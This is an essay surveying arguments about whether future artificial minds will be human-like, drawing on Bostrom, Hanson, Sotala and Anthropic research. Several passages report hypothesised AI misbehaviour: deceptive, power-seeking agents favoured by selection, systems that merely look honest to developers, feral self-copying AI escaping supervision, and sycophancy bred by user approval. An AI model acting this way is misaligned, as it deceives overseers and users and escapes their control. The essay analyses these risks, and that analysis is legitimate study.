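# Will Future Artificial Minds Resemble Human Minds?

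## What would it mean for an artificial mind to resemble a human one?

Some artificial minds might be close copies of human brains running on computers, while others might share little with people beyond an ability to solve problems. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued for decades about which kinds are possible and which would do most of the work in a world where they compete.

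Two claims recur throughout the argument. The first is that systems free to take whatever form works best will outcompete systems held to a human pattern. The second is that the winners may still turn out human-like. These claims are compatible, though people often treat the first as a refutation of the second. For example, a chess player who must copy one grandmaster's choice in every position should lose a match to a good player who may make any move, because the copyist is stuck with the grandmaster's mistakes. But the two players might make the same move in most positions, since the grandmaster's moves were usually good.

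The example also shows the limit of this compatibility. If the grandmaster never made mistakes, copying would be no disadvantage and the match would end in a tie. So if free-form minds clearly beat human-patterned ones, they must differ from humans in at least one way that affects the contest, though they may or may not resemble humans in other ways.

A lot depends on what "human-like" means. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, the economist Robin Hanson questions the common view that computer-like systems will eventually be more productive than human-like ones in almost every job. Human minds currently run only on brains, and computer hardware improves far faster than brains do. If the "software" of a human mind ran on the same hardware as everything else, which system was more productive would depend on which software was better. In this sense, a mind made of silicon can be fully human-like,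 because slow neurons aren't part of what makes a mind human.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984, the British philosopher Aaron Sloman introduced what is now the standard phrase for the range of options, "the space of possible minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan includes in this space the biological minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Many writers now call it "mind design space".

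Sloman paired this space of designs with a space of "niches", the sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He expected no single right architecture, since the diversity of living things shows that many can succeed. Comparing designs usually produces a list of trade-offs, so what "works best" depends on the requirements. The best design for playing Go may be very bad at running a help desk.

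The best-known picture of the space of possible minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He describes a map on which all humans fit in a tiny circle, all biological life fits in a slightly larger one, and the rest of the huge sheet is minds in general (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2014, *The Universe of Minds*). Some writers infer from the size of the sheet that artificial minds will be alien. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a proof that the space is infinite. He treats every mind as a program. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and the copy's favourite number changed to N+1, and this can be repeated forever. The proof works, but it counts two minds as distinct even when they differ only in a favourite number, so we can learn little from it about how deeply minds can differ.

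A more recent version of the idea concerns which parts of the space are occupied. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) placed real systems on maps of this kind, from single cells and slime moulds to brains, robots and people working with chatbots. They found clusters separated by large gaps, which they attribute to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current design. They think the gaps among the simplest systems, those without neurons, are regions that neither evolution nor engineers have reached yet, rather than impossible forms. Machines might fill a gap left by evolutionary history, but where physics rules out a region, they will have to fall into the same clusters as animals.

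### Constrained and unconstrained systems

A constrained system's makers hold it to a human pattern, by copying, by training on human data or by deliberate design, even where another form would work better. An unconstrained system has whatever form works, within the limits of physics, cost and the search that found it. These are the ends of a scale, which three kinds of system illustrate.

A brain emulation is nearest the constrained end. It is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that person would. Hanson calls one an "em" and thinks of it as a fairly direct port of human software to new hardware. Journalists often prefer the term "digital twin", which IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) explains as a re-creation of a single brain that keeps the original's ability to learn and adapt.

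Nobody is close to building a software replica of a human brain. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections, steering a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories because it lacks rules for how experience changes the brain's connections. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the twin is feasible or useful.

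A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, falls somewhere in the middle. Its developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text written mostly by people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task teaches a model so much. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, the model needs some grasp of multiplication. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs to represent what each of them wants and believes. Developers then train the model to give answers they prefer, partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning needs only a way of scoring attempts, not human examples, so it can move a model away from the human patterns it learned in pretraining.

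In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes language models as the product of several pressures. Most of the training signal comes from imitating human text, followed by rewards for solving tasks and then selection for what users approve of. Animals evolved under a different pressure, because failing at a task could mean death. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate humans instead of evolving them.

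Programs that learn a game only by playing against themselves are nearest the unconstrained end. Marks and colleagues note that networks that started from random settings reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games.

Even these programs are some way from the end of the scale, and nothing could ever reach it. People chose the games, the kind of network and the budget. Physics sets limits too. Yampolskiy points out that a mind with infinite computing power could try every possible answer, while any real mind has to use shortcuts that give good enough ones. The search process also shapes the result, which depends partly on where the search starts. Marks and colleagues think deep learning, the method behind all these networks, tends to reuse machinery a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes across the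 vertebrates.

Limits of this sort differ from a human pattern because they apply to every mind. They are also why anyone expects unconstrained minds to have something in common. The biologist Michael Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, argues that all active agents share loops of perception and action directed at goals, bodies or parts that can fail, and the limited viewpoint of a finite being. That seems right, but an octopus has all of these features too, so sharing them would make an artificial mind only slightly similar to a human one.

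### Four respects

A mind can be human-like in one way and alien in another, so it helps to ask about four things separately:

- Internal structure: how the parts of the mind fit together, and what its representations are like (the patterns of internal activity by which a brain or network stands for something).
- Ways of thinking: the concepts, steps, shortcuts and typical mistakes that lie between a problem and an answer.
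- Motives: what the system tends to pursue or avoid, whether or not it has feelings about it.
- Individuality: whether there is one bounded agent with its own memory and history, or something that copies, merges and splits.

Today's AI assistants resemble humans in some of these ways and not in others. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, write that language models have a very different architecture from the brain, but that AI assistants behave in strikingly human ways. Asked why humans crave sugar, one Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Yet language models have also said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, an odd mistake for a system that is good at mathematics. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that researchers will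 find cognitive processes in AI systems that people do not have, and suggests that some parts of human cognition may have no relevance to machines.

Artificial and human minds differ more in individuality. In its constitution describing Claude's intended character, Anthropic calls the model humanlike in many ways but not human, because it can lack lasting memory and many instances of it can run at once. A brain emulation could also run as many copies at once while matching a person in every other respect. If a thousand copies of one emulated lawyer were running, each would think and want as the lawyer did, but "the lawyer" would no longer name one individual. Yampolskiy adds that the copies would begin to diverge immediately as each gathered its own experiences.

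Internal structure is too broad a category for some purposes. Levin contrasts the human mind, built from layers of parts that each have their own agendas, with what he calls the flat architecture of current AI. But in 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a "J-space" inside language models, a set of internal representations that can influence what the model says next. They liken it to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is how a brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes J-space as support for the view that these systems think somewhat as humans do, but grants that such a likeness holds only in the specific respect examined. That caution seems right to me, since we can't infer a system's motives from its having a workspace.

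The word "alien" can also mean several things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates alien capabilities, alien goals and alien ideas, and notes that people could still understand all of these once they encountered them. The paper then raises a stronger possibility, that a model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. It treats whether any trained model does this as an empirical question and sketches how to investigate it.

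### Where a resemblance comes from

Suppose that some artificial mind does turn out human-like in one of these respects. There are three ways that could have happened.

Inheritance is resemblance that exists because one mind was copied from another or learned from its products. It can be hard to spot. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about a secret goal and let it finish the thought, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. People invented this seemingly inhuman motive, and the paperclip-making AI is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's later training rewarded such a goal, and conclude that the model got it from the text it was first trained on.

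Convergence is resemblance that arises independently because different minds face similar problems and limits. The second of the two opening claims depends on it to hold for minds that people did not influence. Convergence among machines alone is not enough because, as Pierucci and colleagues observe, two separately trained systems could settle on the same internal distinction, yet no human might be able to put it into words.

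The remaining source is demand, since people may prefer or require human-like systems. *CogGym* (2026), a project for comparing human and machine cognition, lists some reasons. Accurate imitations of people could stand in for them in psychology experiments and product tests, and machines that think in familiar ways may be safer and easier to work with. Hanson notes that human-like software would also fit existing languages, firms and laws. Companies already act on such preferences. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. But demand can also favor traits that aren't typical of humans. Karpathy thinks that selecting models for user approval makes them sycophantic, which is a human trait but not representative of people in general.

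Demand also makes it harder to distinguish constrained systems from unconstrained ones. If customers pay more for a human manner, an unconstrained system may adopt one because it works, but a law that requires a human manner whatever the drawbacks is a constraint.

Resemblance can come from inheritance, from people choosing humanlike products, or from convergence. Only convergence tells us much about minds that people do not copy, teach or choose, but all three sources can produce the same behaviour. Resemblance is therefore evidence of convergence only so far as inheritance can be ruled out. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A model trained on billions of human sentences will probably sound human whether or not minds in general converge, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to one and the observation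 is very weak evidence of convergence. If a program that had never been exposed to anything made by people came to reason as they do, the ratio could be large.

By this test, a faithful brain emulation is no evidence of convergence, and self-play programs are the best evidence of the three examples. Language models are harder to judge. Friendliness and fear of death appear throughout their training text, so finding either in a model is weak evidence of convergence. The text contains much less about the internal layout of a brain, so a likeness there is a somewhat better candidate, although learning to predict what humans write might itself push a network towards copying how their minds are organised. A future model could also pick up human habits indirectly because, as Marks and colleagues point out, text about earlier chatbots now enters the training data of later ones.

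Researchers also need to rule out demand, and developers have an advantage because they know what they rewarded. Marks and colleagues favour inheritance as the explanation for models' emotional language because they know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly encourage expressions of distress, and because some of Gemini's outbursts seemed to hurt its performance.

Differences deserve the same scrutiny. If a system trained on human writing still departs from human ways of thinking, that ought to count for more than the same departure in a self-taught program, because its training pushed it toward them. But a departure can just be a mistake. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, then reversed itself again. Their best guess is that the model was trying to play a coherent character and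 failed. If so, the episode is poor evidence for an alien way of thinking, and a more capable model might look more human.

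## Why might minds free of human form outcompete human-like ones?

Minds free of human form might outcompete human-like ones because artificial minds need not share the brain's limits. Neurons are slow, a skull holds only so many of them, and nobody can copy a skill from one head to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), suggests that the human kind of mind may be the best design only under limits like these. A different design may be better once engineers can copy parts of minds at will, send signals at high bandwidth between parts of different brains, and build architectures that neurons can't support.

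Bostrom suggests that minds free of human form might outcompete human-like ones. He is arguing against the assumption that evolution will keep producing richer minds because it has done so until now. He grants that abilities might work best in bundles of roughly human size. A mathematics module may have to be compatible with the language module, and both may have to be compatible with whatever makes the decisions, in which case the efficient unit would be something like a whole person. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of that, but he has no evidence against it either, so at this stage his argument only removes a reason for confidence.

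### All work and no fun

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, copied minds outsource so many of their functions to specialist modules that perhaps nobody conscious remains. In another, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness may survive but most of what people enjoy does not. People value humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship for their own sake, and the dispositions behind these pleasures helped our ancestors survive and reproduce but may not help in future. The fittest worker might be one that does only drab, repetitive labour, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The losers in such a contest would be what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake.

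People now spend a great deal of time on things that don't pay and still do fine, but Bostrom argues that this is temporary. The economy has long grown faster than the population, which leaves a surplus to spend on hobbies. The population has grown more slowly because children take years to grow up and because few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Anyone who wanted that would donate to sperm or egg banks, and hardly anyone does.

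Brain emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. Even if they spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of time, while unchecked copying would increase their population exponentially. Incomes would fall until few could afford another copy, and emulations could then keep a hobby only if it paid for itself.

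Hobbies might survive among competing minds as a form of advertising, though Bostrom has several doubts about this. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, and jokes or poems may similarly show off qualities that are hard to observe directly. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as lenders already prefer to judge borrowers by their bank statements than by their Rolex watches. And some extravagant displays have little value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

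The point about auditors seems the most serious, because audits would remove the need for display altogether. But it assumes that an auditor can judge a mind's talent or loyalty by inspecting its internal workings, and today's AI systems are largely opaque even to the people who build them. Until that changes, it may remain easier for a mind to display these qualities than to prove them through an audit.

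### Which advantages belong to the form?

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives one of the fuller lists of what digital minds could do better than people, and considers how each item applies to "uploads", or brain emulations. Only the advantages that an emulation lacks favor minds unlike ours over human-like ones. Most of the commonly listed advantages have a part that comes with the hardware and a part that requires a different kind of mind.

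| Claimed advantage | What digital hardware gives even a brain emulation | What requires a change in the form of the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster thought on faster processors | Methods that need less computation for the same result |
| Copying | Quick copies of a trained worker | Copying one skill alone, which needs separable modules |
| Memory | Backups, and room to run more processes at once | A working memory organised to use the extra room |
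| Self-modification | Spare copies on which to test changes | An architecture that is easy to understand and alter |
| Fewer biases | Possibly fewer errors due to limited computing power | Removal of shortcuts and self-serving habits of thought |
| Stamina | Restarting from a copy saved while rested | No boredom or fatigue in the first place |

The advantages in the hardware column are large even on their own. A mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. According to figures Sotala cites, raising a child in the United States costs over $200,000, and it takes two or three decades to get a productive worker. Copying a digital mind costs only the price of the machine it runs on. An employer of emulations could also use a rested copy to get round tiredness, which looks like a clear weakness of the human form, without altering the mind at all.

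The column on form is harder to quantify. Sotala collects estimates of the computing power that a mind needs. They range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for an emulation, and two estimates for an AI of free design are 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴. Using the closest pair, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, a machine that can run one emulation could instead run ten thousand free-form minds. These are old and very rough guesses, so the ratio could be badly wrong. It is more believable that an emulation needs more computing power, because it has to reproduce biological detail whether or not the detail helps it think. But the extra computation comes from copying a brain in detail, and a leaner program might keep human ways of thinking without it.

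Better software can improve performance as much as better hardware. On one benchmark for production planning, performance improved about 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines account for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. If human thought is anywhere near as inefficient as the 1988 algorithms were, human-like minds would struggle to compete with minds free to use better algorithms. But production planning is a narrow problem with a precise goal, and nobody knows how much general intelligence could gain from better algorithms.

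Overconfidence and hindsight bias are less common among more intelligent people, which suggests that they come partly from limited computing power and that a faster brain might reduce them. Speed probably wouldn't fix other biases. Some psychologists think people evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, whether or not those beliefs are true, and a mind without that habit could be far better at reaching correct theories.

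Emulations may not carry the human form into the future if they can modify themselves. An emulation might edit out its boredom, then its overconfidence, then its need for company. Each edit would help it compete but make it less like the person it came from, so it may stay competitive only by ceasing to be constrained to a human-like form. Hanson thinks that human-like software could still win some jobs on equal hardware. Whether it does depends partly on how many such edits give an advantage.

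### The best of a larger set

Behind all these particular advantages lies a piece of mathematics that needs no facts about brains. Let M be the set of all minds that anyone could build within some budget, and let H be the human-like minds among them. Let V(m) measure how well mind m does in a given environment, in whatever counts there, such as profits or copies made. Then:

max V(m) over M ≥ max V(m) over H

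The proof takes one line. The best human-like mind is also a member of M, so the best member of M can't be worse.

This inequality is the formal core of the claim that unconstrained systems outcompete constrained ones, and it is hard to dispute. But it shows only that the best unconstrained system is at least as good as the best constrained one, which allows a tie, as with the grandmaster who never makes mistakes. To prove that the unconstrained side strictly wins, someone has to show that at least one mind outside H beats every mind inside it.

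Even if the best possible mind is strictly better than the best human-like one, the two may not be very different. Suppose we describe minds by a hundred features, and the best mind matches the best human-like one on ninety-nine of them but never gets bored. It might win every contract, yet a stranger meeting it would mostly notice the resemblance. A small difference can produce a large advantage, and we can't infer the size of either just from knowing that one mind is better.

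Developers also have to find the best design. If a mind were a row of 100 on/off switches, there would be about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible designs, and a laboratory testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. If the human pattern fixed 90 of the switches, only 1,024 designs would remain, and the laboratory could test them in about a millionth of a second. A team that kept to the human pattern would be sure to find the best human-like design, but one that picked at random from all the designs might never find anything as good.

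Real developers don't search at random. A free team can start with the best human-like design and keep any change that improves it. If its tests are reliable, it never ends up worse off than the constrained team, so the competitive argument still holds. But a search that starts from a human-like mind and proceeds by small improvements may well stop close to where it began, so defending the argument this way also makes a human-like winner more likely.

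Bostrom and Sotala give reasons to think that being human-like could put a mind at a disadvantage. The points above don't rule this out, but the case that other minds would outcompete human-like ones has to rest on those reasons.

### Are most possible minds alien?

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from the space of possible minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes biological minds as occupying only a small corner of this space. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* argues that various constraints hold people in a narrow region, and that evolutionary pressures would eventually make very different minds dominant if a broader space were available. This comes close to inferring that the winners will be alien simply because most possible minds are.

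The claim that most minds are alien requires a rule for weighting them, such as counting every program below a certain length. Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds doesn't establish the claim, because it works for human-like minds as well as alien ones, and proportions of infinite sets depend on how the sets are arranged. For example, whole numbers in their usual order are half odd and half even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers for every even one, each number still appears exactly once, but two thirds of the list is odd. Human-like minds would probably be rare under any rule that wasn't designed to favour them, so it seems fair to accept the claim.

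The conclusion still doesn't follow, because future minds won't be chosen at random from all possible designs. Suppose alien designs outnumber human-like ones by a million to one. If developers are ten million times as likely to arrive at and keep any given human-like design as any given alien one, the odds are ten to one that the winner is human-like. If they are only a thousand times as likely, the odds are a thousand to one that the winner is alien. The odds therefore depend on how developers search for designs and which designs survive competition, as well as on how many designs of each kind are possible.

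Machine learning shows how counting possibilities alone can mislead. A network that has learned the right answers to a thousand addition problems could, in principle, give any answers to all the others, and only one of those countless patterns is correct addition. Judging by the number of wrong patterns, we would expect the network to fail on new problems. Yet trained networks often get them right, because training favours some patterns over others.

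*Technology will destroy human nature* gives an even better example, although it uses the example to support the opposite side. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to produce a protein coat, so whatever copied itself fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. The short strand, known as Spiegelman's monster, seems to be a case of an alien form outcompeting a familiar one.

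But strands as short as the monster, at 220 bases or fewer, make up less than one in 10²⁵⁷⁶ of all possible strands up to the original length, because each position can hold any of four bases. If the number of possible strands alone had determined the outcome, the experiment would almost certainly have ended with a longer strand. It ended with the monster because short strands copy faster.

The essay's other example is fish that lose their sight after a few thousand years in a dark cave. Eyeless fish are just as possible in a sunlit lake, but they don't take over there because eyes are useful. So the sound part of the essay's argument has little to do with the size of the space of possible minds. It is that when a constraint disappears, traits that were worth having because of it may become a waste of energy. This argument has to be made trait by trait, and it works much better for some traits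 than for others. Digital workers might well have no use for boredom, but it is harder to think of an environment full of difficult problems in which planning would be a waste.

Counting possible minds does help show which predictions need more explanation. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes only that the answer to most questions about AI may depend on the exact design. Few possible minds share a very specific human trait, such as a taste for gossip, which is a good reason to ask anyone who predicts that future minds will have it what would produce it. A prediction that future minds will remember things needs much less explanation.

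### Losing share while still growing

Bostrom points out that if the competitive argument is right, human-like minds could lose in two ways. Rivals might take their resources until the human-like minds die out, which is what being outcompeted usually means in biology. Or human-like minds might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero.

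A worked example shows how far apart these outcomes can be. Human-like agents begin with 99% of all resources and grow at 2% per period. Their rivals begin with 1% and grow at 2.5%, and both compound continuously. The two groups are equal when

99e^(0.02t) = e^(0.025t), so t = ln(99)/0.005 ≈ 919 periods.

By the time the two groups have equal wealth, the human-like group owns about 96 million times what it started with. After roughly 1,838 periods, its share of total wealth has dropped to 1%, though its wealth is still growing at 2% per period. If a period is a year, the groups reach parity in about 900 years. In a fast digital economy where a period is a week, they reach it in less than eighteen years.

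A small, lasting advantage in growth rate eventually overcomes almost any head start, and the size of that advantage matters more than the size of the head start. If the rivals begin with 0.1% of resources instead of 1%, they reach parity after about 1,381 periods, which is only half again as long. With the original 1% start, doubling the gap in growth rates to one percentage point cuts the wait to about 460 periods.

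The example assumes that resources never run out and that nobody steals. But resources can grow at most as the square of time, so the exponential growth has to end. After that, one group can expand only at another's expense, and whether the human-like minds keep what they have depends on property rights. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect theirs forever against more efficient rivals.

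He thinks that even the gentler outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. But he also says that the aim should be to maximise the total that eudaemonic agents own, and that other agents, such as property-owning robots without feelings, might raise this total while reducing their share. So on his view a falling share isn't bad in itself, but it is bad if the human-like minds would have had more without the competition.

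### Changing what pays

Because fitness depends on the environment, Bostrom proposes changing the rewards by taxing the more ruthless ways of organising a mind and subsidising eudaemonic ones. In the growth example, a levy of half a per cent of the rivals' resources each period would bring both groups to 2% growth and hold the shares at 99 to 1. He prefers this to a ban, which would lose useful work. He also thinks that trying to prevent ruthless minds from ever appearing wouldn't work. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental mutations, but minds also change through learning, growth and new combinations of parts, and some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

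Funding from people who care about human-like minds may not be enough to preserve those minds. Bostrom worries that stronger agents may rob weaker ones or lobby for laws that have the same effect, and that the original population's values may drift. There is also a free-rider problem. If a million people would each like eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they may all spend the money on something else.

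A country that imposes a levy will grow more slowly than a neighbour that doesn't, so selection then goes on between countries instead of within them. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process, meaning a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code shared by everyone. He acknowledges that creating one could make a permanent global tyranny more likely, which is a serious risk to take if the danger a singleton guards against turns out not to be real.

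He also describes a less drastic possibility. In a struggle over resources, eudaemonic and ruthless agents could form alliances with each other, and advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an ally. Some eudaemonic agents could then end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. Plants and animals can't make such deals, so the ecological rule that the less efficient competitor dies out may not apply to advanced minds.

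### Wild selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection already acts on AI and will make it selfish. Boudry and Friederich lay out his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since many exist, new ones build on old ones, and the successful ones survive in the market.

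Selection of this kind tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mostly among relatives or where others return favours, and highly advanced AI systems would neither be our relatives nor need our help. Hendrycks also expects competing companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the agents that perform best, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. The subset argument applies here too, since an agent willing to cheat has all the options of an honest one and some additional ones.

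Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and it has mostly produced meek, obedient animals. The result depends on who does the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to train, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Engineers also borrow ideas across competing product lines and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes the process even less like blind evolution.

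Competition between companies doesn't necessarily undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Boudry and Friederich say the same of nuclear power. They concede that AI is a harder case, since it has far more uses and ways to fail than a reactor, and its makers understand it less well. On the last point, they answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA.

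The comparison with aviation seems too optimistic, however, because everyone can see a plane crash, but developers don't notice when an agent successfully deceives them. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". Developers who select for honest behaviour may likewise get systems that are good at looking honest. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish before it will hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks's particular argument, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, and they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out other catastrophes involving deception.

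They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selfish and domineering ones could well emerge. Fierce competition might make these systems more like people in one respect, by giving them a drive to dominate. *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry's shorter essay on the same subject, describes that drive as a legacy of our own evolution that we tend to project onto machines.

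A third possibility is that AI systems design their successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent systems would submit to blind selection when they could plan their own development. But the result would still depend on what those systems want, and under competitive pressure they may want whichever design is most likely to win.

The domestication reply also does little to answer Bostrom. Breeders select for what is useful to them, and a firm that buys bookkeeping has no reason to want a bookkeeper that is selfish or one that loves dancing. Customers might want an obedient, tireless worker with no interests outside the job, and human control over which systems get copied would then help bring about the all-work future.

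## Could human-like minds hold their own on equal hardware?

If brain emulations ran on the same chips as other programs, they would differ only in their software, and Hanson doesn't think human-like software would obviously lose.

The usual objections, which overlap with Sotala's list of digital advantages, are that other software could have fewer biases, better memory and easier self-modification. It could also communicate more widely and rest on formal theories of learning and decision. Hanson replies that these complaints apply just as well to the software we already have. This is easy to believe of a thirty-year-old payroll system that nobody fully understands or can safely change. But the reply seems not to cover every complaint, since an ordinary database remembers better than a person does.

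In August 2017, Hanson ran two informal polls of his Twitter followers. One asked which current kind of software most software in the distant future will resemble. The other told people to assume that all such software will resemble either the software in our brains or the software we write now, and asked which would win where. Given only those two options, about a quarter expected the human-like kind to "lose big". People expected it to lose mainly because they thought whole new categories of software would appear.

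Hanson concludes that most people have no specific complaint about human-like software, but believe that the space of possible software is huge and that something better will turn up. He thinks this is a poor reason to single out human-like software, because a new category would start with less past investment and fewer other systems designed to work with it.

The polls are weak evidence, since the respondents followed an economist who had written a book about emulations. The expectation of something new looks better now than in 2017. Nobody wrote the inner workings of a language model line by line or copied them from a brain, so language models are arguably the kind of new category the respondents had in mind. They also avoided the disadvantage Hanson described, because they learned from text in which people had already stored centuries of work.

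Hanson claims only that human-like software is at least as likely as any known competitor to have winning descendants. He expects those descendants to change a lot, so they may no longer be human-like, just as whales descend from land mammals but live in the sea.

### Why brains might be good code

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson gives a positive reason to think that brains contain unusually good software. It relies on two ideas from programming, abstraction and modularity. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces of code with one general piece. Modularity means limiting how much the pieces depend on each other, so that changing one requires few changes elsewhere. If a shop's software calculates sales tax in twelve places, a programmer could make it more abstract by using a single routine for all twelve. The software would be shorter, but twelve parts would depend on that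 routine.

Brain tissue takes up space and burns energy, and evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware. A new ability therefore required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact way of organising what was already there. Hanson thinks evolution selected for compact arrangements over eons, and that the result is highly abstract and well integrated but not very modular.

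Programmers have plenty of cheap memory, so they can write new code from scratch. They keep their code modular because people can predict what a small, self-contained piece of code will do, but they put only limited effort into organising the whole. Software written this way tends to "rot". Each change makes it more fragile and harder to adapt, until starting again takes less work. People also become less flexible with age, but Hanson sees little sign of rot in the much older brain systems we use to learn.

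Hanson's theory explains several differences, including why brains survive local damage so well and why nobody can easily cut out a useful piece of one. But he built the theory to fit differences he had already noticed, and evolution doesn't always organise things well. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck and back up because evolution couldn't redesign the route from scratch.

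Hanson proposes a test that doesn't depend on the differences he started with. Evolution wrote brains, brains write programs, and some programs write further programs, which he calls "code-cubed". If well-integrated authors produce well-integrated code, then code-cubed should be more modular than human-written code, worse organised and quicker to rot. A programmer replying to the essay confirmed that code generated automatically from a database's layout goes out of date fast, and that people regenerate it instead of editing it. That fits the theory, but regenerating such code takes almost no effort, so programmers would have little reason to edit it even if it were well organised.

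### Who would do which jobs?

Hanson predicts from these differences that "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details". A brain uses its whole bulk even for a simple sum, so ordinary software should do better on small, narrow problems. It should also do better where conditions change so fast that the code would soon need rewriting anyway. Brains should keep broad, stable tasks that require coordination with many others. An airline might use ordinary software to price each seat and have an emulation decide whether to merge with a rival.

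He adds that each kind of code works more easily with its own kind, so whichever kind already does the surrounding jobs has an advantage. Suppose a manager coordinates with ten workers, who deal only with the manager, and all eleven are human-like. Another kind of system could do any of the jobs for $20 a day less, but each link between two different kinds costs $5 a day in misunderstandings. Replacing the manager first would save $20 a day and cost $50. Replacing one worker saves $20 and costs only $5, so the firm starts with the workers. Once it has replaced four of them, replacing the manager saves $20, removes four mismatched links and creates six, for a net gain of $10 a day. The advantage therefore protects the manager's job at first, but not until most of the workers have been replaced.

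Hanson's point that human-like software fits existing languages, firms and laws applies to bodies too. Stairs, door handles and hand tools give a robot's designers a reason to include legs and hands, even if wheels and a clamp would work better in an empty room.

But these surroundings mostly reward a human-like interface. A contract has to be in a language the other party and the court can read, but how the drafter's mind works matters little. Language models already write fluent English, so the cost of a mismatched link may be closer to $1 than $5, and at $1 the firm could profitably replace the manager first. Surroundings also change with the workers in them, and the owner of a warehouse staffed by wheeled robots has no reason to build stairs.

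Hanson also argues from the history of technology that an old technology lasts when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. People still walk although they have cars and trains, and still build with wood although they have steel. Asphalt, however, carries far more traffic than gravel.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the newcomer's advantage varies across tasks along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The old technology keeps the tasks where the advantage is negative, which is a share of

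Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When μ equals σ, the old technology keeps about 16% of tasks. When μ is twice σ it keeps about 2.3%, and at three times σ only about 0.13%.

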